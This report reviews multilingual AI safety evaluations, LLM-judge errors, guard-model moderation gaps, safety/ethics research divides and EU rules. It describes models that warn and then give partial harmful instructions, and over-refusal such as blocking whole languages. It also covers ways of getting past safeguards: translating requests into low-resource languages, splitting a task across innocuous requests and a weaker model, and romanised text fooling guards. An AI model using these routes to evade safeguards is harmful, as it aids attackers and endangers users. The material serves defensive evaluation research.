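Some failures were less obvious than directly answering a harmful request. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes warned the user but then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In Farsi, a mostly safe answer could include bad advice. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the English answer recommended avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities, while the Farsi answer recommended talking to the neighbour directly. In 21 of 496 comparisons,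 the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not. Bad advice like this endangers the Farsi speaker who follows it and is of no use to an outsider.

The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time. Replying in English makes the service worse for people who don't read it, but it could help an attacker who had translated a request into Farsi, because they wouldn't need to translate the answer back.

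### Where human and machine graders disagreed

The institutes also had an LLM judge grade the same answers. Its grades differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or lower in Swahili, so disagreement did not simply grow as data became scarcer.

A modest rate of disagreement can hide a serious fault in the judge. The Japanese team published a full comparison for 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

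| | Unacceptable according to people | Caught by the judge | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| The other model | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The judge and the human graders agreed on whether an answer was acceptable for 90% of one model's answers and 95% of the other's. Agreement was high because most answers were acceptable and both the judge and the people passed them. But the judge missed 59 of the 111 answers (53%) that people found unacceptable, and it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Its grades therefore put the two models' failure rates at 10.3% and 2.8%, compared with 20.3% and 7.5% from the human grades.

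The judge erred most often on answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also had trouble with polite refusals. The models tended to avoid a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and in Farsi the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. In one French test, the model declined to reveal a password but repeated it in the same sentence, and the judge marked the password as safe.

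The human grades have weaknesses too. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their grades and made the disagreement look smaller. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they looked again. Each language had its own graders, and the French grader was sometimes stricter when French and English answers said much the same thing. According to Vij and colleagues, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. Up to a fifth may therefore have come from the graders, which is enough to matter when languages differ by only a few points. The main results also come from a single run of each prompt.

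### The Singapore red-teaming challenge

In November and December 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a challenge in which people tried to make AI models produce stereotypes. More than 350 participants from nine countries tested four models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that participants got the models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in the regional languages. The biases concerned region, ethnicity and gender.

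That comes to about three stereotypes per participant. This count does not give a failure rate without the number of attempts. The challenge was better suited to finding kinds of harm that nobody had listed. For example, someone from Indonesia might soon try a stereotype about a district of Jakarta, which a set of prompts translated from English would be unlikely to contain.

Stereotypes mainly hurt the people they describe, so the challenge's results are evidence of fairness gaps. The challenge did not test whether an outsider could use the same languages to get dangerous help.

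### Languages in tests for catastrophic misuse

The Forum's brief addresses that question for the most dangerous subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Tests on these subjects are overwhelmingly in English. The brief argues for extending them to other languages because attackers do not all work in English and some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages. English-only tests may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

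It recommends that developers focus less on refusals and more on *uplift*, the amount a model adds to what a user could achieve without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, such as what the same person could find by searching the web in the same language. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer about a pathogen in a language with few scientific websites. That answer could greatly help someone who reads only that language but add nothing for someone who can search in English. The baseline should therefore depend on who the attacker is. An outsider who translates a request into Zulu gains only what they could not have learned from English sources and the model's English answers.

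Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers:

1. full capability tests for priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, and variety of scripts and language families
2. basic capability tests for a further set
3. a minimum level of safety, with some targeted research, for low-resource languages

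It makes an exception for jailbreaks, where testing should cover more languages. An attacker can choose whichever language the model is least safe in, even if few people normally use it with the model.

The brief also advises developers to have native speakers write the tests, to check LLM judges separately in each language, and to publish results by language, type of harm and attack method instead of as a single score.

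Several problems remain open. It is unclear whether safeguards weaken outside English because of the model, the filters around it, or both, so the brief recommends testing the model and the filters separately. Few people are both native speakers of a small language and experts in a field such as virology. Translators, translation services and grading platforms could leak dangerous test questions, and export laws may restrict who can see them. Researchers still need to study how cultural differences affect CBRN and cyber risks.

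The brief contains no measurements of its own. It cites the study by Zhang and colleagues for its claim that safety can deteriorate outside English, but 6 of the 16 models in that study did worst in English. The case for testing more languages holds even if English isn't the safest, and it is stronger if nobody can predict which language is weakest.

### What developers publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a long safety report with a new model. The reports' main tables for harmful requests do not break down results by language.

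Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and general knowledge in many more languages. It ran its safety tests both through the programming interface, without standing instructions, and on its chat website, where the standing instructions include reminders to be careful.

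| Test | Languages | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 7 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 7 | 0% | 0.34% |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 42 | 94.0% | not applicable |

The effect of pooling the languages depends on how high the failure rate is. Through the programming interface, the model failed on 5.33% of harmful requests. If every language had the same number of requests, this could mean 5.33% in each of them. It could also mean 2% in six and

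7 × 5.33% − 6 × 2% = 25.3%

in the seventh. The table doesn't show which is closer to the truth. On the website the pooled failure rate was only 0.47%, which leaves much less room for a hidden gap. Even if all the failures had been in one language, its rate would have been 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%. The zero for false refusals is the most informative figure, because a total of zero means that none of the seven languages had any. In those seven languages, then, Anthropic's test found no sign that people outside English pay for safety with extra refusals when they use the programming interface.

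None of the seven languages in the refusal test is low-resource. The knowledge test covered many more languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Anthropic therefore measured the model's knowledge in at least 35 languages that it left out of the refusal test. In those languages, a dangerous combination of ability and weak safeguards could go unnoticed. The average of 94.0% does not prove that the model is good at Yoruba, but it makes poor language ability less likely to prevent harmful answers there than it was for GPT-4 in Hmong.

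The harmful-request figures also describe the model without the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies in its products, so users might be better protected than these figures imply. The figures don't measure whether that monitoring works as well in Hindi as in English. The Forum wants developers to distinguish between the model and the filter in this way when they test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives its main results by type of harm. Because the prompts represent difficult examples from real use, the test is realistic, but a language that few customers use will probably be rare in it unless OpenAI adds it deliberately. A model could then do worse in that language without visibly changing the score.

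OpenAI reports the worst case for one kind of attack. An automated attacker gets several attempts and can adjust its approach after each answer, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. A developer could apply the same rule across languages, as Yong and colleagues did when they combined their results for four languages.

### Moderation in use

Social media companies were using automated moderation years before chatbots built on large language models became common, and researchers have studied how this moderation treats different groups. It can fail people by removing their harmless messages or by leaving up abuse against them. Sabadin and colleagues collect evidence of both failures.

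The evidence of wrongful removal mostly concerns English. Sap and others found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In 2021, Dias Oliva and others ran a widely used toxicity-scoring service on tweets by prominent drag queens. It rated many of their accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. Röttger and others tested four systems that same year, two of them commercial, on harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group. The systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly, and the commercial ones did worst.

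The evidence of missing protection comes mostly from other languages, including the failures over Myanmar and Ethiopia, so the two kinds of evidence describe largely different groups. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both kinds of failure happen because systems judge a message by its words instead of what it does, and that the same people may therefore suffer both.

To test this, they ran five open systems on sentences in eleven languages, written or checked by native speakers. Some sentences expressed hatred without slurs or insults, and others were harmless but resembled hate, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. The table gives results for the two most capable systems, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

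| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi, so Arabic speakers faced both failures. Both systems handled the romanised Hindi text so poorly that they flagged fewer sentences of every kind, hateful or harmless. Because they flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, an auditor who looked only at wrongful removals would mistakenly conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best.

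A larger model did not solve the problem in Arabic and Hindi, the two worst-served languages. The researchers calculated how often each system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the other nine languages, the rate rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers found the same sentences much easier, with 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

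This is good evidence that the systems treat languages unequally, but weaker evidence for a single cause. The researchers concluded that the systems judge by words because the systems did worse than native speakers, but a system could also do worse because it can't read romanised Hindi at all. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were designed to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. The researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in the view that behaviour matters more than vocabulary.

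These gaps are serious, but they are mainly fairness gaps, because an outsider has little to gain from posting undetected hate speech in Arabic unless the aim is to hurt Arabic speakers. They could affect more people where companies use the same guard models for their intended purpose, which includes screening requests to chatbots. If a guard model misclassifies romanised Hindi in those requests as badly as it does in hate speech, people who don't speak Hindi could use it to get past the guard. Sabadin and colleagues did not test this.

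### Looking for real misuse

The translation experiments show that an attacker could use a neglected language to get around safeguards, but evidence that attackers do so is much harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways to evade safeguards by changing language, but cites no case in which a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state used one. Sabadin and colleagues document severe harm in neglected languages, but no case of a person switching to one to evade a chatbot's safeguards.

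Attackers may not need to exploit language gaps. The security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws, but got no complete attack from that model alone. It had partial success by splitting the work into requests that each looked legitimate and using a weaker model for the dangerous part. This approach does not depend on language.

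The lack of a published case is still weak evidence that the misuse doesn't happen, because a safeguard that fails to stop a request may also fail to record it. Suppose a company's monitoring detects half of all misuse in English and one case in twenty in Zulu, and ten people misuse the model in each language. On average, the company would find five of the English cases. It would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none of the Zulu ones, and its investigators could then honestly report that they had seen no misuse in Zulu.

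They would also have to work out why someone wrote in Zulu. A fraudster from Durban may be using their first language, and weak protection in Zulu would still matter then, even though they didn't choose the language to exploit it. To find deliberate switching, a company could count the accounts that had a request refused in one language and soon sent the same request in another. This would miss attackers who began in the rarer language, and it would work only if the company could recognise the translated request. But it would measure real use of the gap, which a test with simulated attackers can't do.

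## Whether safety and fairness work should share audits and priorities

Anthropic tested its model's knowledge in far more languages than it tested the model's refusals. Testing both in the same languages would show whether the model is capable but poorly protected in any of them. Such tests are rare, perhaps partly because people who study attacks on AI seldom work with those who study its unfairness.

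### How far apart the fields are

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, the field that includes most research on fairness. The sample contained 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on *engagement* (how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions) and *integration* (how far it brought the two fields' concerns together). A paper that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged.

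Excluding 19 papers without full text, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Only 59 scored 3 or more on both scales, which the researchers call *critical bridging*. Another 72 combined the fields' concerns without engaging with the other field's positions, and 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its framing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't detect a refusal. Someone writing a paper about the inner workings of a neural network may have had no reason to mention fairness. The count of 59 is also uncertain. The researchers checked all the papers that the model had first placed in the three rare groups, but only 100 of the roughly 3,400 disengaged ones. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of those as disengaged, correcting the errors would add another 67 papers to the count. Agreement between the model and the researchers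 was modest at first. It improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement isn't an independent check.

Their most relevant finding is that none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to attacks, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. At that rate, 59 papers would include about 12 on the topic. One of the researchers assigned topics from titles and abstracts, with at most three per paper, so a bridging paper may have discussed attacks without getting the label. Ethics researchers have also begun to study jailbreaks and data poisoning. Still, papers that join the two fields tend to discuss whose values AI should follow, and they seldom discuss which groups' safeguards fail.

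*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also reports a divide in who writes papers together, with 83.1% of collaborations staying within one field. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, then labelled authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers.

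The 83.1% figure appears to cover only collaborations between specialists, leaving out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety specialists worked within their own field 73.5% of the time and ethics specialists 68.2%, and these rates give exactly 83.1% overall if ties to mixed authors are excluded. The specialists are still clearly divided, since random pairing would have kept only about half of their collaborations within one field.

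Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields. Path lengths are better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

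### What a shared audit would record

Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating groups fairly. A coverage audit could start more simply, with a table that has one row for each language, dialect, format or subject and the same six entries in every row.

| Entry | How to measure it | Use for security | Use for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
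| Capability | Share of ordinary requests that get a usable answer | Shows how much an attacker could gain | Shows who gets poor service |
| Attack success rate | Harmful requests, with useless answers counted separately | Shows where safeguards fail | Shows who has weak protection |
| False refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Exposes repairs that only block | Shows who is denied help |
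| Origin of training data | Who wrote it, translated it and checked it | Shows where poison could enter | Shows whether speakers' own writing is included |
| Number of users | Current users, plus people who might use a better version | Shows how much honest traffic a filter would affect | Shows how many people the gap affects |
| Ease of entry | Time, money and skill an outsider needs | Shows whether the gap could endanger others | Shows which gaps only the affected group will report |

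The entries are most useful when read together. A low attack success rate could mean that the model refuses harmful requests, refuses everything, or doesn't understand the language, and readers can tell which from the capability and false refusal entries. A small number of users may itself be a result of the gap, because people stop using a system that serves them badly.

Existing studies often compare only one type of error across groups. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of programs that detect whether someone is using a photograph or mask to fool a face scanner. The testers compared how often the programs rejected genuine faces in different groups, and found that the rate differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on whether hair covered the forehead. They did not directly compare how often fakes got through in each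 group, which determines who is easiest to impersonate.

In *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) tested whether defences for programs that recognise spoken commands protect speakers equally across gender, accent and age. For each group, they attacked the program with increasing strength and plotted its accuracy. The area under that curve shows how well a defence protects the group over the whole range of attacks, and *defence parity* is the largest difference in this area between any two groups. For defences that reject suspicious recordings, they also measured how often each group's genuine commands were rejected.

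Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, protected some groups more than others, in no simple pattern. One method of rejecting suspicious recordings treated groups more equally than another. Richards and colleagues point out that false rejection rates can be equal across groups but still high, so an audit should record each group's rate as well as the differences between groups.

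An audit also has to be repeated when the model changes. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) cite a study of eight languages in which factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. They warn that safety fixes could likewise become "English-only upgrades", and want developers to check each fix in low-resource languages.

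No audit can cover everything. Kanepajs and colleagues note that speakers could mix 7,000 languages into millions of hybrids. A developer could run short tests on many kinds of input and thorough ones on a few, much as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Choosing the inputs before seeing any results would also avoid the selection problem of case reports.

Publishing the table would help speakers choose a system and press for repairs, but it would also show attackers where each system is weak. A developer could first give the full results to a regulator and to representatives of the affected groups, then publish each row once the gap is repaired or a fixed period has passed, whichever comes first. Without that deadline, a developer could keep an unrepaired gap secret indefinitely.

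### One audit, two orders of priority

Safety and fairness teams may share a table of audit results and still disagree about which row to address first. In this invented example, the failure rate is the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards.

| Language | Users | Failure rate | Usable answers | Users × failure rate | Failure rate × usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million | 30% | 90% | 1.5 million | 27% |
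| B | 80 million | 10% | 90% | 8 million | 9% |
| C | 2 million | 50% | 10% | 1 million | 5% |

A team that wants to protect as many users as possible might multiply users by failure rate, which gives the order B, A, C. A team worried about outsiders would care more about how often an attacker gets a usable answer. If safeguard failures and usable answers are independent, multiplying their rates gives the order A, B, C.

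Suppose the budget can reduce only one language's failure rate to 1%. Repairing B would lower the total in the fifth column from 10.5 million to 3.3 million, but an attacker could still succeed 27% of the time by using A. Repairing A would cut the attacker's highest success rate to 9%, but the total would only fall to about 9 million.

Language C comes last in both orders, although its speakers have the weakest protection and nine in ten of their answers are unusable. A team that followed Rawls and started with the worst-off would put C first. So fairness alone doesn't settle the order either, because helping the most people and helping the worst-off can lead to different choices.

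The teams would still need to coordinate. If developers improved the answers in C until 90% were usable but left its safeguards alone, an attacker's success rate there would rise from 5% to 45%, the highest of the three. Improving service for C's speakers would then give everyone else a new way to attack the system. Developers would need to repair the safeguards along with the answers, and a team that saw only its own half of the table might not realize this.

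### The same blind spots

People who favour joint work argue that safety and fairness researchers are looking for the same neglected inputs. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues audited web text out of concern about the quality of data for small languages, and their findings led other researchers to show that poison in such data could spread to a major language pair. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, both fields also study how systems perform on inputs unlike their training data, though safety researchers mostly ask whether performance drops, while ethics researchers ask for whom it drops.

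Safety and fairness problems overlap only partly, since attackers can use a made-up cipher that disadvantages no community, and they gain nothing from a program that misjudges the gender of dark-skinned women. The two fields also have different goals. Someone defending against attackers tries to lower the success rate of the most effective attack, and can stop working on a language once another attack is easier. If a jailbreak in plain English works 40% of the time, lowering the success rate in language A from 27% to 5% won't hinder a competent attacker, but it will protect A's speakers from harmful answers.

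Equal treatment may not be enough for some groups, such as people whose violent partners have installed apps on their phones to spy on them. Android normally warns the owner about malware and disables it, but Kleidermacher and colleagues learned from research and from support groups for victims that removing the spying app can provoke an attack. These users need a different kind of protection than other users do.

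These are reasons to keep separate goals and rules for when to stop. The case for measuring together still holds, because both teams need to know A's failure rate, even if they disagree about how to respond to it.

### The same data

Requests written by native speakers can test safeguards and reveal false refusals, so both safety and fairness researchers can use them. Good local data also helps fix models. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study in which only 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success rate of jailbreaks by more than half. Banerjee and colleagues describe models that looked safe on standard toxicity measures but gave answers local people found insulting or harmful. Training on their judgements reduced the problem without making the answers less useful.

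If an audit lists a language as a weak point, a company may use that information to treat its speakers as suspects and monitor everyone who writes in it. If 500 of language A's 5 million users were outsiders exploiting the gap, monitoring every user would mean watching 9,999 honest people for each attacker.

Software can make the same mistake without anyone intending it. Richards and colleagues imagine a factory robot that rejects commands it takes for attacks. Nobody has tested it on a wide range of voices, so it keeps rejecting commands from young men with Indian accents, mistaking the unfamiliar accent for an attack.

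A company can avoid much of this by testing the system instead of its users. It can pay speakers to write the test requests, count users only in total, and keep the audit's results from the staff who decide which accounts to investigate. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company must still look at real accounts to find out whether outsiders use a gap. Somebody therefore has to limit what data it may collect and how long it may keep them. Looking for people who repeat a refused request in another language would at least target suspicious behaviour, though it would sometimes also catch bilingual people rephrasing an honest question.

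### Lower cost

Safety and fairness teams that share translators and graders save on the most expensive part of a multilingual audit. Running the tests is cheap by comparison. Kanepajs and colleagues sent 200 requests in each of 24 languages to five models, using Google Translate and an LLM judge. The 24,000 requests cost an estimated $134.54, or about half a cent each. If people had graded the answers at one minute each, the work would have taken 400 hours, and finding the right people for a small language can take far longer.

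The easiest repair, however, may be to block the language. Blocking A would cut the attacker's best rate from 27% to 9%, but 5 million people would lose a model that usually works for them. If C were blocked, 2 million people would lose the model and the attacker's best rate would stay at 27%. An audit that recorded only attack success in the blocked language would count both as perfect repairs.

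In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues found no documented case of a developer blocking a whole language, though developers had restricted abilities such as singing and generating images. Milder defences can also make a model less useful to a language's speakers. Telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer but less suited to the language and its context, and one method of generating multilingual safety examples made models refuse more harmless requests.

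If a developer blocked a language, the false refusal entry would show it immediately, because the rate for that language would be 100%. The developer could also limit how much any repair may raise false refusals. For a very dangerous subject, it might still be reasonable to restrict answers temporarily in a language where the safeguards fail. Restricting questions about making pathogens harms speakers far less than blocking their whole language, and an end date would keep the restriction from replacing a repair.

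Android's developers faced a similar choice with encryption. The cheapest phones lacked the hardware to encrypt files quickly, so Android exempted them from the encryption that nearly all other phones had. In 2019, Google's engineers developed a method fast enough for those phones, which made the exemption unnecessary. Developing the method took more work than an exemption or a ban, but it protected the owners of cheap phones without taking anything away from them.

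### Wider political support

Small groups often struggle to get public money. According to figures in Kanepajs and colleagues' paper, only 2.2 million people in the European Union, about 0.5% of the total, have one of its low-resource official languages as their first mother tongue. If weak safeguards in those languages endanger everyone, the other 99.5% also have a reason to pay for better safeguards.

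But the same argument gives them no reason to pay to close a gap that endangers only the people who live with it. Work on Language C would wait, and so would work on moderation systems that fail to stop incitement against a minority in its own country. Some ethics researchers already complain that money and talent go to speculative catastrophes while marginalised groups suffer harm now. Roytburg and Miller call this the *distraction argument*. A fund that ranked languages by the danger their gaps pose to outsiders would create the same problem within multilingual work.

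Support for fairness work that is based on security risk can also disappear when the evidence changes. Some recent models have their weakest safeguards in English. If that became normal, attackers would have little reason to use Swahili, and a Swahili programme justified only by security would lose its justification even if the model still served Swahili speakers badly.

A developer or government could reserve part of the budget for gaps that endanger only the people directly affected, and justify it by the harm to them. Banerjee and colleagues argue along these lines when they call multilingual safety a matter of fairness and participation. But a reserved budget can be cut, and better measurements won't protect it from people who see no reason to help. This is the main reason to share an audit without letting the danger to outsiders set all the priorities.

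### Two proposals

Kanepajs and colleagues want the European Union to require two reports from developers of the most advanced models, one on ability in the EU's 24 official languages and one on jailbreaks in every natural language. They ask only for reporting at first because there is no agreed test to base a minimum standard on. Disclosure rules in other industries, such as emissions rules, have led to firmer limits over time. They also want independent auditors with more access than ordinary users, public money for data in small languages, and citizens' juries to find out which abilities people value.

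The difference in scope makes sense for security, since an attacker isn't limited to official languages. But it would leave Zulu in the jailbreak report and out of the ability report, making a low attack success rate in Zulu impossible to interpret. The fix would be to require developers to report all six audit entries, or at least capability and false refusals, for every language in which they report jailbreaks.

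Reliably covering "all languages" is also unrealistic, because most of the world's 7,000 languages lack good translation software and trained graders. Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have limited capacity and that companies might treat the reports as a formality. They don't explain how to settle conflicts between groups of users or weigh economic benefits against safety.

Security engineers routinely use *threat modelling*, in which they list how an attacker might get past each protection. Kleidermacher and colleagues at Google suggest also asking how a user's ordinary circumstances could weaken a protection when nobody is attacking. A phone owner may put off a security update because mobile data is expensive, or approve a dangerous request because the warning is badly translated. The team surveyed consumers in eight countries and found very large differences.

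| Share of smartphone users | Japan | Germany | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have had a phone stolen | 2% | 9% | 58% | 56% |
| Very concerned about the mobile data that updates use | 12% | 11% | 60% | 59% |
| Use accessibility features | 9% | 7% | 78% | 77% |

The last row matters because Google's 2022 analysis ranked abuse of accessibility services as the second most important Android malware technique. Users who have already turned on such a service are easier targets. The row probably overstates the danger, though, since one of the most popular features was larger text, which doesn't require giving another app control of the phone.

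The survey shows why a team that tests security only on new phones with fast connections could miss the conditions many people live in, but it does not measure how many people were attacked because of those conditions. Independent security ratings for phones, one of the remedies, would help buyers compare models but do little for those who can't afford a better one. In Kenya, 79% of users who knew their phone's price range had one that cost less than about $300.

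### What European law requires

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on language. Kanepajs and colleagues argue that unequal safety standards could violate it, but they describe linguistic inclusion as a legal duty of state institutions, so what the Charter requires of a private developer is much less clear.

The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, deals more directly with developers. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Recital 110* lists "model fairness and model security" among the conditions that influence such risks. This links the two, but a recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty to test any particular language.

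The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detail. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support, and Meta said it would not sign. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

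Several provisions bear on the six entries of a coverage audit.

| Audit entry | Nearest provision in the safety chapter |
|---|---|
| Capability | Providers must run evaluations in the "modalities" relevant to the risk, such as text or audio |
| Attack success rate | Safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks well enough for the risk |
| False refusals | A recital encourages methods that reduce risk while keeping beneficial abilities |
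| Origin of training data | Reviewing data for signs of poisoning is one suggested way to gather information |
| Number of users | It is one possible source of systemic risk to consider |
| Ease of entry | The number and ability of potential attackers is another |

None of these provisions mentions languages or dialects. The chapter also suggests community consultations and other research into effects on vulnerable groups, but only as examples, so a provider can choose other methods. Kanepajs and colleagues had hoped the consultations on the Code would introduce their reporting requirements.

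A regulator could still argue that some multilingual testing is necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires tests to match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Any attacker can use a translation service, so tests that match attackers' abilities should include languages they could switch to. Tests that match expected use should include the languages of the provider's customers. In the invented example, matching attackers' abilities would mean testing A first, while matching expected use would mean testing B first. A provider could reply that the summary's examples, which include computing power, tools and prompt writing, don't mention translation.

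The Code does less for people affected by a fairness gap that endangers no one else. Providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and the Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. But under the Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. A safeguard failure that mainly affects Yoruba speakers in Nigeria would be unlikely to qualify unless someone could use it to cause harm in Europe. Under the Code, scrutiny should also be proportionate to systemic risk, so gaps that endanger people outside the affected group will tend to get more of it.

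The European Commission offers all providers of general-purpose models a separate transparency chapter, which covers the origin of training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers fill in a form with the sources and scope of their data and any steps against bias. They must give the form to the regulator on request, and the Code encourages them to publish it. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later. Models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

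Even if a provider tested Yoruba or Sinhala, speakers of those languages might never see the results. Full safety reports go to the regulator, and CSET criticises the Code for requiring public summaries only in limited circumstances. Outside researchers would then have to repeat the tests to find out in which languages a model's safeguards are weak.
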